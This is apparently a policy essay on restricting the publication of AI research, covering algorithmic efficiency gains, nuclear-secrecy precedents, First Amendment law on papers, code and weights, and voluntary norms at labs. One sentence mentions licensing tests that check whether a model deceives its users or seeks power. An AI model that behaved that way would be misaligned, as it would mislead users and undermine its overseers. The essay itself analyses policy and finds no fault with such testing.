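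The plan depends on having few people to watch. The MIRI team estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and reports a common belief that only a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences. The team expects that thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to restricted research, and Scher's later study expects much the same. Two large governments could interview that many people, though doing so would be extraordinarily intrusive for a branch of computer science.

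The team is less confident about small secret projects. Intelligence agencies would probably notice a large effort, but a few people exploring an alternative to current AI might need only ordinary computers.

### Why limits on large developers decay

The draft restricts research as well as large training runs because of an argument that also applies to developer-only rules:

1. What a model can do depends on the amount of computation used to train it and on the quality of the algorithms.
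2. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given capability about threefold each year.
3. Some advances are much larger. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' progress at once.
4. A limit on large training runs does not stop people from improving algorithms.
5. A fixed limit therefore allows more capable models every year, unless a restriction on research also binds the people who could improve the algorithms.

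Both rates come from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. The table shows what a steady threefold improvement would do over five years. Its last column gives the number of H100s that would be needed to do what 16 can do now.

| Years from now | Operations for a capability that now takes 10<sup>26</sup> | H100s equivalent to 16 today |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 5.3 |
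| 2 | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 0.2 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 0.07 |

After five years the saving is 3<sup>5</sup>, or 243-fold. A model that today requires a frontier developer would then need less than half the treaty's upper limit. The last column is more worrying for an inspector, because by the fourth year a home PC could do what takes a 16-chip cluster today. This is based on MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty, which puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer computers. The team doubts that anyone could monitor home computers and thinks it would be wrong to try.

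Another advance as large as the transformer would raise the five-year saving to about 1,750-fold and reduce the requirement to 5.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because the threefold average probably already includes some past jumps.

The threefold rate is a historical average, and progress in 2025 and 2026 may well have been faster, since AI systems now do some of the research. But a fixed limit becomes less effective over time whatever the exact rate, and a faster rate gives governments less time to respond. If efficiency doubles each year, a capability that now takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations would fall below the treaty's 10<sup>24</sup> limit in 6.6 years. At a threefold annual improvement it would take 4.2 years, and at fivefold 2.9.

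The argument is weaker against a developer-only disclosure rule than against a limit on training, because it assumes that better algorithms keep reaching everybody. If frontier developers stopped publishing, outsiders would have to find more of the improvements themselves and would probably progress more slowly. If they needed two years to make one year's progress at the present rate, the computation they needed for the capability would fall about 16-fold over five years instead of 243-fold, to about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The rule would still become less effective over time, but more slowly. The length of the delay depends on how many of the important ideas come from frontier developers, and on whether outsiders can tell which ideas work at scale.

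### How far the nuclear comparison holds

The MIRI team cites the born-secret doctrine as a precedent for restricting AI research. Nuclear secrecy had three advantages that AI secrecy may lack: officials could recognise dangerous information, rivals could not easily replace it, and nobody could use it without large physical facilities.

A nuclear censor knows to look for the critical mass of plutonium or the details of an isotope separation plant, but a paper describing a dangerous training method may look like any other paper on making software run faster, and its authors may not know what the method will do in a larger model. Nuclear officials also had an easier task because Congress had restricted almost the whole subject. They mostly had to ask whether something concerned nuclear weapons or fuel, and seldom whether it was a *significant* advance. The treaty requires a judgement about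 significance. The team proposes giving that judgement to a permanent office, as the United States does for nuclear secrets. The office could answer researchers' questions and revise the boundaries as the field changed.

Secrecy is most useful when rivals can't discover the same thing themselves. In 1940, American scientists withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. This mattered because German scientists got the same measurement wrong and spent the war trying to obtain enough heavy water instead. Even nuclear secrets later became easier to work out independently. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources.

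AI methods are probably easier to reproduce than wartime nuclear data. Several companies are working on the same problems, their researchers change jobs, and many experiments need only modest equipment. The treaty would bind all of these companies and researchers in every member country, which is a good solution if countries join and comply, but it would do little if one capable country stayed out.

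The comparison is strongest on facilities. A bomb design is useless without fissile material, and frontier training currently needs thousands of specialised chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that TSMC uses. Governments could monitor these companies much more easily than ideas. But a researcher can rent chips over the internet, which has no nuclear equivalent. Better algorithms also steadily reduce the number of chips that a given model needs, whereas no improvement in bomb design removed the need for fissile material. The team's main reason for restricting research as well as hardware is that chips will stop being a bottleneck if algorithms improve enough.

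### Whether the ban can be narrow

The MIRI team concedes that restricting research is controversial and "normally a bad idea", but it expects "negligible collateral damage outside of AI", even though the ban would have to be fairly broad within the field. The treaty explicitly permits work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate models and robots for specific tasks. It also lets the coalition approve larger training runs for purposes it considers safe.

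One objection is that all this monitoring could serve an authoritarian government. The team replies that superintelligence in the hands of a few people would concentrate power far more. It adds that the United States already restricts the publication of nuclear research, and that limits on each agency's authority could reduce the danger of abuse. The reply's persuasiveness depends on the prediction that superintelligence is close, so someone who doubts that prediction has much less reason to accept the monitoring.

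The claim that the ban is narrow is plausible for other sciences, since a chemist could still use AI to design drugs and a hospital could still train a model to read scans. It is harder to accept for AI research. Article VIII covers "significant" gains in capability and "dramatic" savings in computation, but the team's commentary extends the ban to *all* research that might make training more efficient.

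The exemption for particular uses also becomes unclear when a specialised project produces a general method. Suppose the hospital's engineers find a way to train their scan reader with a tenth of the computation. They can publish the method if it works only on scans, but it is restricted research if it would work equally well on a general-purpose model. To find out whether it would, they might have to run an experiment they aren't allowed to do.

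## Free-speech limits on restricting publication

In the United States, the hospital's engineers could challenge such a ban in court under the First Amendment, which bars Congress from making any law "abridging the freedom of speech". The amendment binds governments and not companies, so a laboratory may keep its own training method secret and hold its staff to confidentiality contracts. But the amendment does apply to a law that forbids the laboratory to publish.

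A judge would first decide whether the restricted material is speech. If it is, the government has to justify the restriction. Stopping a publication in advance needs a stronger justification than punishing it afterwards, and a rule about subject matter needs a stronger one than a rule about the time or place of speech.

Mark and Scher applied these tests to two policies, licensing AI models and classifying AI research, and found licensing easier to defend. The study is now titled *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025). MIRI, where Scher works, presents it as a starting point for others because constitutional law is outside the team's expertise.

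### Papers, source code and weights

Research papers are the clearest case for free-speech protection. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), Chief Judge Martin cited an older Supreme Court decision that gave full protection to ideas about "the advancement of truth, science, morality, and arts". Mark and Scher expect courts to protect AI research at universities, and probably at companies too, though perhaps less fully.

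Free-speech protection is harder to apply to source code because people read it and machines run it. The leading cases date from the 1990s, when export rules required a licence to publish encryption software online. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption method called Snuffle, but the State Department refused him permission to publish the code or the paper describing it. He sued in 1995 and won in the district court. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him two to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It did not rule on machine-readable object code.

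That ruling is no longer law. In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit voted to rehear the case with more judges, and Chief Judge Hug withdrew the panel's opinion (Hug 1999, *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*). The government then loosened its rules, so the rehearing never took place. Bernstein challenged the new rules too. According to his press release, *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (2003), a government lawyer told the court in October 2002 that officials would not enforce several parts of the new rules. In July 2003 the district judge ruled for the government, finding that Bernstein lacked standing to sue (Brausch 2016, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*). The government neither settled with Bernstein nor withdrew the case before it reached the Supreme Court, though some later accounts say it did one or the other.

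Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. Officials let him export a printed textbook chapter that contained such code, but the same chapter in electronic form could need a licence. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. That holding still stands. But the court did not decide whether the export rules were valid, because the government had just amended them, and it sent the case back for reconsideration. So neither professor's case produced a lasting appeals court decision on whether the government could require the licence.

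The Third Circuit took a stricter view of code in February 2026, in a case about a New Jersey law against distributing files that can make a 3D printer produce a gun. It held that code is not automatically protected. Whoever claims protection must show that the particular use of the code expresses ideas, and judges should consider the kind of code, who is sending it to whom, and why. A capacity to inform is not enough, since robbing a bank also teaches onlookers how to rob one. The company that wanted to share the gun files lost because its complaint never explained what the files communicated. Its petition, Defense Distributed (2026), asks the Supreme Court to decide whether communicative code needs this extra proof. New Jersey filed its opposition on November 25, according to the Supreme Court's *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026) docket, and the justices have not yet said whether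 they will hear the case.

Even under the Third Circuit's approach, the laboratory with the tenfold cheaper training method could probably claim protection for code it posted so other researchers could check the method. It would have a weaker claim for a finished program that simply trained models more cheaply.

Model weights have an even weaker claim to free-speech protection. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, points out that even an expert can't read billions of numbers the way a programmer can read a few lines of Python, and that people share weights mainly so that a computer can run them. Mark and Scher agree. Rozenshtein allows for exceptions. A ban on sharing weights might violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model at all, although most people use hosted models. If somebody posted weights as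 a protest against AI regulation, the government would need an important reason unrelated to the protest to restrict the posting.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, Mozilla and others have warned the Commerce Department that courts might find a First Amendment problem in export controls on publishing weights. They have some support in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), where the Second Circuit presumed that even object code is speech when one programmer sends it to another. Interpretability researchers also learn from weights. Rozenshtein replies, borrowing from the law professor Orin Kerr, that people can also learn how padlocks work by examining one, yet nobody thinks that handing over a padlock is speech. This argument is convincing for a public release, but less so when one research group sends weights to another to study.

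### Findings that a model produces

Scholars disagree more sharply about whether what models write is protected speech. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* that nobody with speech rights is communicating when a chatbot answers a question. The model has no rights of its own, Salib says, and its answer is no more the developer's speech than a child's speech is its parents'.

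TechFreedom, a think tank, argues from listeners' rights instead. Its *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) relies on Supreme Court decisions that let Americans encounter ideas and judge them for themselves, whatever their origin. The Cato Institute goes further and treats AI tools themselves as speech because they reflect their developers' views and choices. Sunstein (2024) takes a middle position in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, arguing that although AI isn't human, restricting it can raise serious free-speech issues if human writers or readers bear the burden. Courts have barely begun to decide whether AI output is protected speech. Lyons (2026) reports in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that the first court to face the issue was "not prepared" to call a model's output speech at that early stage, and that the case then settled.

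This dispute matters most for rules about what a hosted model may answer and less for publication, because a company that checks a model's result and publishes it under its own name is speaking for itself. If Anthropic's researchers wrote a paper on the cryptographic weaknesses, it would probably count as their speech even if a model had done most of the mathematics.

### Stopping publication in advance

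A prior restraint is a government order or licence requirement that stops speech before it happens. Courts presume such restraints are unconstitutional. Mark and Scher distinguish "classic" restraints, which forbid publication outright, from administrative ones, which require permission.

In June 1971 *The New York Times* began publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified Defense Department history of American involvement in Vietnam, and the government asked the courts to stop it. The Supreme Court refused by six votes to three. Its short unsigned opinion held only that the government had not met its heavy burden of justification. Lawyers now quote a test from a separate opinion by Justice Potter Stewart, who would have stopped publication only if it would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". Only one other justice, Byron White, joined Stewart's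 opinion, though Mark and Scher present its test as the Court's own standard. White added that the government might still be able to prosecute a newspaper after it published.

In March 1979, the trial judge in *United States v. The Progressive*, Robert Warren, thought the government had met Stewart's standard. He barred *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which Howard Morland had pieced together from public sources and interviews. Warren did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, but he feared that it could help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner. He distinguished the case from the Pentagon Papers, which concerned past events, and noted that the Atomic Energy Act expressly allowed an injunction.

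The ban lasted about six months. Other people looked for the same information, and on September 16 a Wisconsin newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter in which a computer programmer named Charles Hansen explained much of it. The government dropped the case the next day, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article that autumn. No appeals court ruled on Warren's decision, so other courts don't have to follow it.

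Mark and Scher doubt that the government could meet Stewart's standard for AI research. In 1979 it could point to the known effects of hydrogen bombs, but in 2025 nobody had shown that AI could cause comparable destruction. Their doubt is reasonable for some findings but too broad for others. A working attack on cryptography that banks still used would be a fairly strong candidate for an injunction, because criminals could use it as soon as they read it. The cheaper training method would do harm only through a model that somebody later trained and misused, so even severe damage would be hard to call direct or immediate.

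### Licences and their safeguards

A legislator might require laboratories to ask permission before publishing, rather than forbid publication. The Supreme Court set conditions for such schemes in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. Mark and Scher list four safeguards that courts now look for: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a judge, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

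The encryption rules did badly by this measure. Judge Fletcher, writing for the panel in Bernstein's case, found that they gave officials "boundless discretion" and lacked adequate procedural safeguards. The opinion has no legal force now, but current AI policy has some of the same defects. If the White House framework became binding, its secret definition of a covered model would be hard to reconcile with the requirement of clear standards. The June 2026 export letter to Anthropic applied no published standard either, but no court ruled on it. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that Anthropic chose to cooperate, and Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that the software company Legion dropped its suit after the models became available again.

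Export law's exclusion for published material usually avoids a conflict with free speech, and the *Harvard Law Review* essay on Fable describes the exclusion as codifying First Amendment values. If the Commerce Department narrowed the exclusion so that it no longer covered training methods, Bernstein's arguments would apply again.

A more careful scheme might require a laboratory to send its paper to a named agency, which would have 14 days to approve it or go to court. In court, the agency would have to prove that the paper meets a published definition of danger. This would satisfy the four safeguards, but the definition would be difficult to write. For example, a ban on methods that cut training costs by more than half is clear, but it covers plenty of harmless work.

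Mark and Scher prefer licensing for several reasons. A licence application can be approved, so licensing is less like censorship. Safety tests can focus on a model's conduct, such as deceiving its users or seeking power, rather than on opinions. And courts have repeatedly upheld rules on software because of what the software does. Mark and Scher think administrative law would cause a licensing agency more trouble than free-speech law would. Under the "major questions" doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance, and no agency has such authority over AI capabilities. Even with a new statute, White House review of a rule can take 90 days, and public comment can take another 30 to 60 days, or up to 180 for a complex rule.

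However, they compare licences for *models* with secrecy for *research*, so both the type of restriction and the thing restricted differ. Licensing looks easier to defend largely because a model is a product and its weights may not be speech, and neither reason would apply to a licence to publish a paper.

### Strict and intermediate scrutiny

Courts also distinguish laws that target the content of speech from those that don't. A state law against showing cannabis in public service announcements is content-based because it depends on what the announcement shows, while a law against televising any public service announcement after 10 p.m. is content-neutral. Content-based laws must pass *strict scrutiny*, which requires a compelling government interest and a narrowly tailored rule. Content-neutral laws face *intermediate scrutiny*, under which the interest need only be important, the rule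 must be substantially related to it, and speakers must have other ways to communicate.

A ban on papers about cheaper training is content-based because it singles out one subject. The government could argue that a ban on source code targets what the code does when it runs. The Second Circuit accepted this argument in *Corley* and upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs. Martin also chose intermediate scrutiny for encryption code. But the argument doesn't apply to a paper in plain English, which has no effect until somebody understands it.

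National security is a compelling interest, and the government doesn't always have to prove that an attack is imminent. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid a charity from training two designated terrorist groups to resolve disputes peacefully, because any help could free the groups' resources for violence. Mark and Scher think the same reasoning could support limits on releasing open models. That reasoning would offer less support for restricting a published paper. The charity wanted to work directly with the groups, and the Court stressed that people could still speak independently on any subject, as a laboratory does when it posts its method for everyone.

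The government needs evidence under intermediate scrutiny too. Martin, quoting the Supreme Court, wrote that it must show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that the rule will reduce them directly. The trials with novices could supply some of this evidence for a rule on model weights, but hardly any for a rule on algorithmic insights.

### When the rule binds only frontier developers

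A developer-only rule restricts far less speech than a law that binds everyone who holds the information. It does not cover university researchers, whose academic freedom courts would be keen to protect, or journalists, who would have a strong defence. A journalist who received leaked research could cite *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), in which the Supreme Court protected broadcasters who aired an illegally recorded telephone call about a public issue, because they had taken no part in the recording.

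The First Amendment protects commercial speech less than other speech, but this lower standard applies mainly to advertisements and other offers to do business. A scientific paper doesn't become an advertisement because a company wrote it. If the government argued that frontier developers are commercial speakers, the argument would work better against a product announcement that promoted a cheaper method than against a paper.

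Agreements are a firmer basis for restricting publication. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had promised to submit anything he wrote about the agency for review before publication, but in 1977 he published a book about the fall of Saigon without doing so. The government conceded for the purposes of the case that the book contained no classified information. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court still ordered him to hand over his profits and submit future manuscripts for review. Three dissenting justices objected that the majority was enforcing a form of prior restraint.

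Officials could put similar terms into frontier developers' defence contracts, security clearances, or licences to use classified test results. Staff who signed the terms individually would remain bound after they left. But Snepp had learned secrets in a government job, whereas a laboratory's own training method is not government information. Courts also don't let the government demand silence in return for an unrelated benefit. An agreement limited to what a laboratory learned from classified tests would therefore be more likely to survive a legal challenge than one covering everything it discovered by itself. A company could also avoid the terms by turning down the contract.

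Singling out a few speakers raises a separate problem. Minnesota once taxed the paper and ink that newspapers used but exempted the first $100,000 a year, so in 1974 only 11 publishers owed anything, and the *Minneapolis Star and Tribune* paid about two-thirds of the total. The Supreme Court struck down the tax in 1983, partly because a power to target a few large publishers is easy to abuse. A restriction on speech that began at $500 million in revenue would invite the same objection. The government could reply with *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), in which the Court tolerated special rules for cable companies because they controlled the wire into each subscriber's home, and argue that frontier developers' ability to test a method at full scale also sets them apart.

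A rule aimed at one company would look worse, particularly if the company had quarrelled with the government. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on its First Amendment claim against the Pentagon, which had tried to label the company a supply-chain risk after a public dispute. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that a narrower case was still pending in another court. The ruling would help a laboratory argue that a disclosure restriction on it alone was really a punishment, although the Pentagon's measures didn't restrict disclosure.

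The other difficulty is that a law can restrict too little speech. A law is *underinclusive* if it leaves alone conduct that does the same harm, which makes judges doubt that the government takes the harm seriously. Florida once made it illegal to name the victim of a sexual offence in the mass media but not to spread the name in other ways. In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), the Supreme Court overturned a newspaper's liability under that law. It held that a state which punishes truthful publication must apply the ban "to the smalltime disseminator as well as the media giant". A developer-only rule would deliberately bind frontier developers while leaving everyone else free to publish the same research.

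The defence would probably rely on *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), which Mark and Scher also cite. Florida barred judicial candidates from personally asking for campaign money, but let their committees ask. The Court upheld the rule because it covered the conduct most likely to damage confidence in judges, and because narrow tailoring need not be perfect. A government could likewise argue that frontier developers make the most dangerous findings and can confirm that they work. This argument would be plausible for a discovery that took a huge experiment, but much less so for a method that a university group could find by itself. The government also has to offer more proof that the restricted parties differ from everyone else when the rule covers fewer of them.

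### Europe

European courts weigh similar interests under a more flexible test than US courts use. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights permits limits on expression that are "necessary in a democratic society" for purposes such as national security. Article 13 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects scientific research, subject to proportionate limits. Judges ask whether a restriction has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim and goes no further than necessary. A licence requirement like the one for Fouchier's influenza paper is therefore easier to defend in Europe than in the United States.

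A government needs good reasons to restrict publication. In *Hertel v. Switzerland* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a researcher whom Swiss courts had forbidden to claim that food from microwave ovens was dangerous. The Court thought his view, though a minority one, belonged in a debate about public health.

In the *Spycatcher* case, *Observer and Guardian v. United Kingdom* (1991), the European Court of Human Rights reviewed British court orders that barred two newspapers from reporting the memoirs of Peter Wright, a former intelligence officer. It accepted the ban for the first year, while the information was still confidential, but not after July 1987, when an American publisher released the book and anyone could import a copy. By the same reasoning, a European laboratory could ask a court to lift a disclosure restriction once an outsider had published the method.

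## Voluntary publication norms among researchers and laboratories

Researchers and companies can also hold back findings without a law requiring it, by following publication norms. A norm can start as soon as enough people agree to it, but it has no penalties, so it depends on everyone who holds the information choosing to cooperate.

### The fission papers of 1939 and 1940

In early 1939 physicists in New York and Paris were trying to learn whether a uranium nucleus releases neutrons when it splits. If it released enough of them, each split could cause more, and the chain reaction might power a bomb. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how Leo Szilard tried to keep the answer from Nazi Germany. The physicists at Columbia University asked *Physical Review* to delay their papers, and at the end of March Szilard's friends proposed a wider pact to Frédéric Joliot's laboratory in Paris.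 Authors would still send papers to journals to establish a dated claim to the discovery, but the journals would not print them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange copies privately.

Two leading British physicists promised their support, and a group in Washington agreed to withhold future papers. Joliot refused. His team strongly doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that seemed to come from two refugees with little standing, and feared losing credit and funding to anyone who broke it. A news service had also wrongly reported that Americans had already published the same result. In April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, and Columbia released its papers too. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began supporting research on nuclear energy.

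A second attempt to withhold fission research succeeded in 1940. The Americans withheld a graphite measurement that German scientists later got wrong, and a paper in which Louis Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb. In June two physicists at Berkeley, who had not seen the connection, published the first step of that route. The protests that followed helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuade journal editors to send him papers that might be sensitive. Within weeks Breit's committee controlled all American publication on fission, and the government took no part. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account of the bomb project, Smyth called the arrangement "very successful", although war work soon left physicists with few papers to submit. Many of the withheld papers appeared in *Physical Review* in April 1946, according to APS News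 (2024).

The war explains much of the difference. German troops were defeating France by June 1940, and physicists who would have opposed censorship six months earlier now accepted it. Scientists in France and Britain had been withholding their own work since the war began, so Americans had less reason to fear that a rival would publish first. Breit also expected to publish the papers eventually with their original dates, so physicists had less to lose by waiting. Nearly every important American physics paper also went through one editor, whereas AI researchers can post their papers online themselves, so no single editor could hold them back.

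### The Asilomar conference

In 1974 a group of American biologists called for a voluntary pause in some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The next year scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed on precautions that were stricter for experiments that seemed more hazardous. The pause reduced this research, but Soviet scientists continued it, and their government had recently begun a secret biological weapons programme.

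The Asilomar conference restricted experiments but left biologists free to publish the results of any work they did safely. In 2012, influenza researchers similarly began a pause of about a year on the kind of work behind the H5N1 papers. For AI, both are closer precedents for the reported pause in cryptography research than for restricting disclosure.

### Voluntary review of cryptography papers

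In the late 1970s, academics and the NSA disputed who could publish cryptography research. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) recounts that an NSA employee, writing as a private individual, warned a professional society that its planned conference might break export law. The Patent Office also imposed a secrecy order on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, but lifted it after protests.

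A group of nine, mostly academics but including the NSA's chief lawyer, then looked for a compromise. It considered compulsory review but thought researchers would cooperate more readily with a voluntary scheme. Under the plan it recommended in 1981, the NSA invited authors to send it their manuscripts when submitting them to a journal. The agency would promptly propose any cuts or delay, and explain them as far as it could. An author who disagreed could ask for a review by five people, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals had to take part or follow the advice.

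By 1982 the voluntary review scheme had handled about 46 papers. The NSA objected to two, and in both cases everyone accepted the solution. This record is weak evidence of success because it includes only papers that authors chose to send. The NSA feared that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through. Davida, the only dissenter in the group, feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review. A law review article, *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, later declared that the scheme had failed and called for legislation.

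Wallerstein warned that cryptography was an unusually easy case. It had a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and an agency that understood the subject and objected to very little. AI as a whole is a much larger field, with tens of thousands of people attending its main conferences. Reviewing only a handful of frontier developers would be more manageable, but the reviewing agency would still need staff who could recognise a dangerous training method.

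### From GPT-2 to conference checklists

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report by Brundage and colleagues, brought this debate to AI. It suggested that researchers in especially sensitive areas assess the risks before they publish, and consider sharing some work only with trusted groups. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 was the first prominent test of such restraint. The company released the smallest version in February 2019, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November.

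By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Outside researchers had found that people considered the model's text convincing. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output, which the company thought too low to rely on alone. The delay gave people time to do this work. But the apparent absence of misuse could mean either that the delay had helped or that the model had never been very dangerous, and there was no comparison group to show which.

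Critics doubted OpenAI's motives as well as its results. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, report that one critic suggested withholding the model was either futile or a way to create hype. They proposed treating content, timing and audience as separate choices. A laboratory could, for instance, publish its results at once, release the code six months later and give the weights only to vetted researchers. Whittlestone and Ovadya also pointed out that most AI researchers already left out some of what others would need to repeat their work, often for practical or commercial reasons.

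Conferences and professional bodies responded mainly by asking authors to write about risk, which authors can do while still publishing everything. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began requiring a statement of each paper's broader impact. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies, universities and civil society groups, recommended in 2021 that researchers discuss possible harms in their papers and that reviewers consider them.

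Researchers' habits had changed less than the guidelines. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) surveyed people who work on language technology, mostly academics in Europe and North America. Of the 48 who completed the survey, 77% called misuse of research somewhat or very important to their own work, but only 46% thought about it often or always. When asked how they prevented misuse, 31.8% said they did nothing, which was the most common answer. Another 22.7% tried to choose harmless topics. The sample is small, and people who care about misuse were probably more likely to finish the survey, so the true share who do nothing may be higher. The answers also date from spring 2022, before ChatGPT. The paper proposed a checklist on misuse that conferences could add to their existing ethics forms.

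### What frontier developers withhold

Google announced in 2019 that it would review research for potential abuse before sharing it. Whittlestone and Ovadya quote the factors it considered: the scale of the benefits and harms, how unusual the finding was, and what could reduce the risk.

By 2025 Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, was reportedly also delaying some papers to stop competitors from benefiting from them. The *Financial Times* reported that April that the laboratory had toughened its internal review and introduced a six-month embargo on some "strategically sensitive" papers about generative AI, according to Nolan's *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026). Papers that revealed valuable techniques or weaknesses in Google's products had become particularly hard to publish. The *Financial Times* had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists,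 according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing research.

Other developers' recent decisions vary with the type of information. Anthropic and OpenAI kept their cryptographic methods secret, while Reflection released Beam's weights but withheld some information about its biological-weapons test.

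### Safety reasons and commercial reasons

A laboratory has a safety reason to withhold a finding that somebody could use to cause harm, and a commercial reason to withhold one that a rival could profit from or that might put off customers. Both reasons apply to a training method that cuts costs tenfold, so a company could honestly cite safety while mainly protecting its lead. Whittlestone and Ovadya worried that laboratories would use the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves.

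The subjects of withheld papers can suggest why a laboratory withheld them. None of the factors that Google listed in 2019 concerns competitors, whereas the 2025 embargo was reportedly meant to keep techniques from them. A paper about a product's weakness is harder to classify, because publishing it could both help attackers and bring bad press. If the laboratory still blocks the paper after fixing the weakness, it is probably protecting its reputation.

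The end date of a delay also helps indicate its purpose. A delay for safety should last until defenders are ready. Six months is a convenient head start on a rival, but it has no obvious connection to the time defenders need.

Whom the laboratory tells in the meantime also matters. A company worried about misuse has a reason to warn the government and anyone who could fix the problem, as Anthropic and OpenAI did, while one worried about competitors has a reason to tell nobody.

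The best evidence would be the laboratory's review records, which would show how many papers reviewers blocked, what reasons they gave, and whether managers responsible for products had a vote. An outside auditor could read these records without making the papers public.

A laboratory's motive for withholding research matters even when another motive would have led to the same decision, because it predicts what the laboratory will do in other cases. A company that cares only about staying ahead of its rivals will keep a harmless efficiency technique secret, but it has no reason to withhold a dangerous finding that no rival wants, particularly if the finding makes its model look impressive.

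### Why the burden falls mainly on frontier developers

Voluntary restraint already resembles a rule that applies only to developers, although nobody designed it that way. Academics need publications to get jobs and grants. Szilard recognised this in 1940, when he suggested paying young physicists extra for papers they held back. Company researchers draw a salary whether or not they publish, and their employer may profit from secrecy and can require them to submit papers for review. Frontier developers also have more findings worth withholding.

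Restricting publication can still drive some researchers away from a company. Nolan reports figures from Zeki Data, a firm that tracks technical staff, for hiring in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. DeepMind's share of research and engineering hires there fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26. Zeki's researchers think the stricter publication rules may have contributed. Current and former staff also mentioned better pay elsewhere, shares in companies about to go public, and low morale, so the effect of the rules alone is unknown. Of those who left in the past year, a quarter went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. If the embargo drove some of them away, it sent people who knew DeepMind's methods to the competitors it was meant to hide those methods from.

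### What happens when somebody defects

A secret lasts only if everyone who knows it stays quiet. Suppose several groups have the cheaper training method, and each independently has a 95% chance of keeping it secret for a year. The chance that all of them keep it secret is 0.95<sup>3</sup>, or 86%, with three groups and 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 36%, with twenty. In practice, groups also watch one another, and the fear that a rival will publish first makes each less willing to wait, as it did in Paris.

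Someone who is not a competitor can also break a norm against publication. In 1989 Xerox refused to let its researcher Ralph Merkle submit a paper on new encryption methods to a journal. John Gilmore, a programmer with a copy, posted the paper on an internet discussion group. In the accompanying message, *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available* (1989), Gilmore said he had heard that the NSA had threatened to stop buying from Xerox. The NSA could not threaten Gilmore in the same way because he sold it nothing. Xerox had also distributed the paper for months without conditions before the NSA heard of it. Gilmore offered printed copies for $10 and argued that export controls no longer applied to the paper because it was now published.

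Laboratories withhold research more reliably for profit than for safety. Keeping a training method secret for commercial advantage benefits a laboratory even if its rivals publish all of theirs. If the only aim is to prevent misuse, secrecy achieves little once someone else has released the method, and the laboratory may as well publish its own version and take the credit. Frontier developers can therefore be relied on most to withhold findings that are also commercially valuable, and least when publishing helps their business, as it does for a company that wants programmers to adopt its open-weight model.

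One group's decision to publish need not end an effort to withhold research. When the first French paper appeared in March 1939, Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia, thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard answered that the number of neutrons was still unpublished, and that if Columbia stayed silent, it could read Joliot's results without revealing its own, which would eventually persuade him to stop publishing too. Columbia didn't stay silent long enough to test this. But the findings withheld in 1940 were still valuable despite everything published in 1939, and Weart concludes that late secrecy may be "far better than never".

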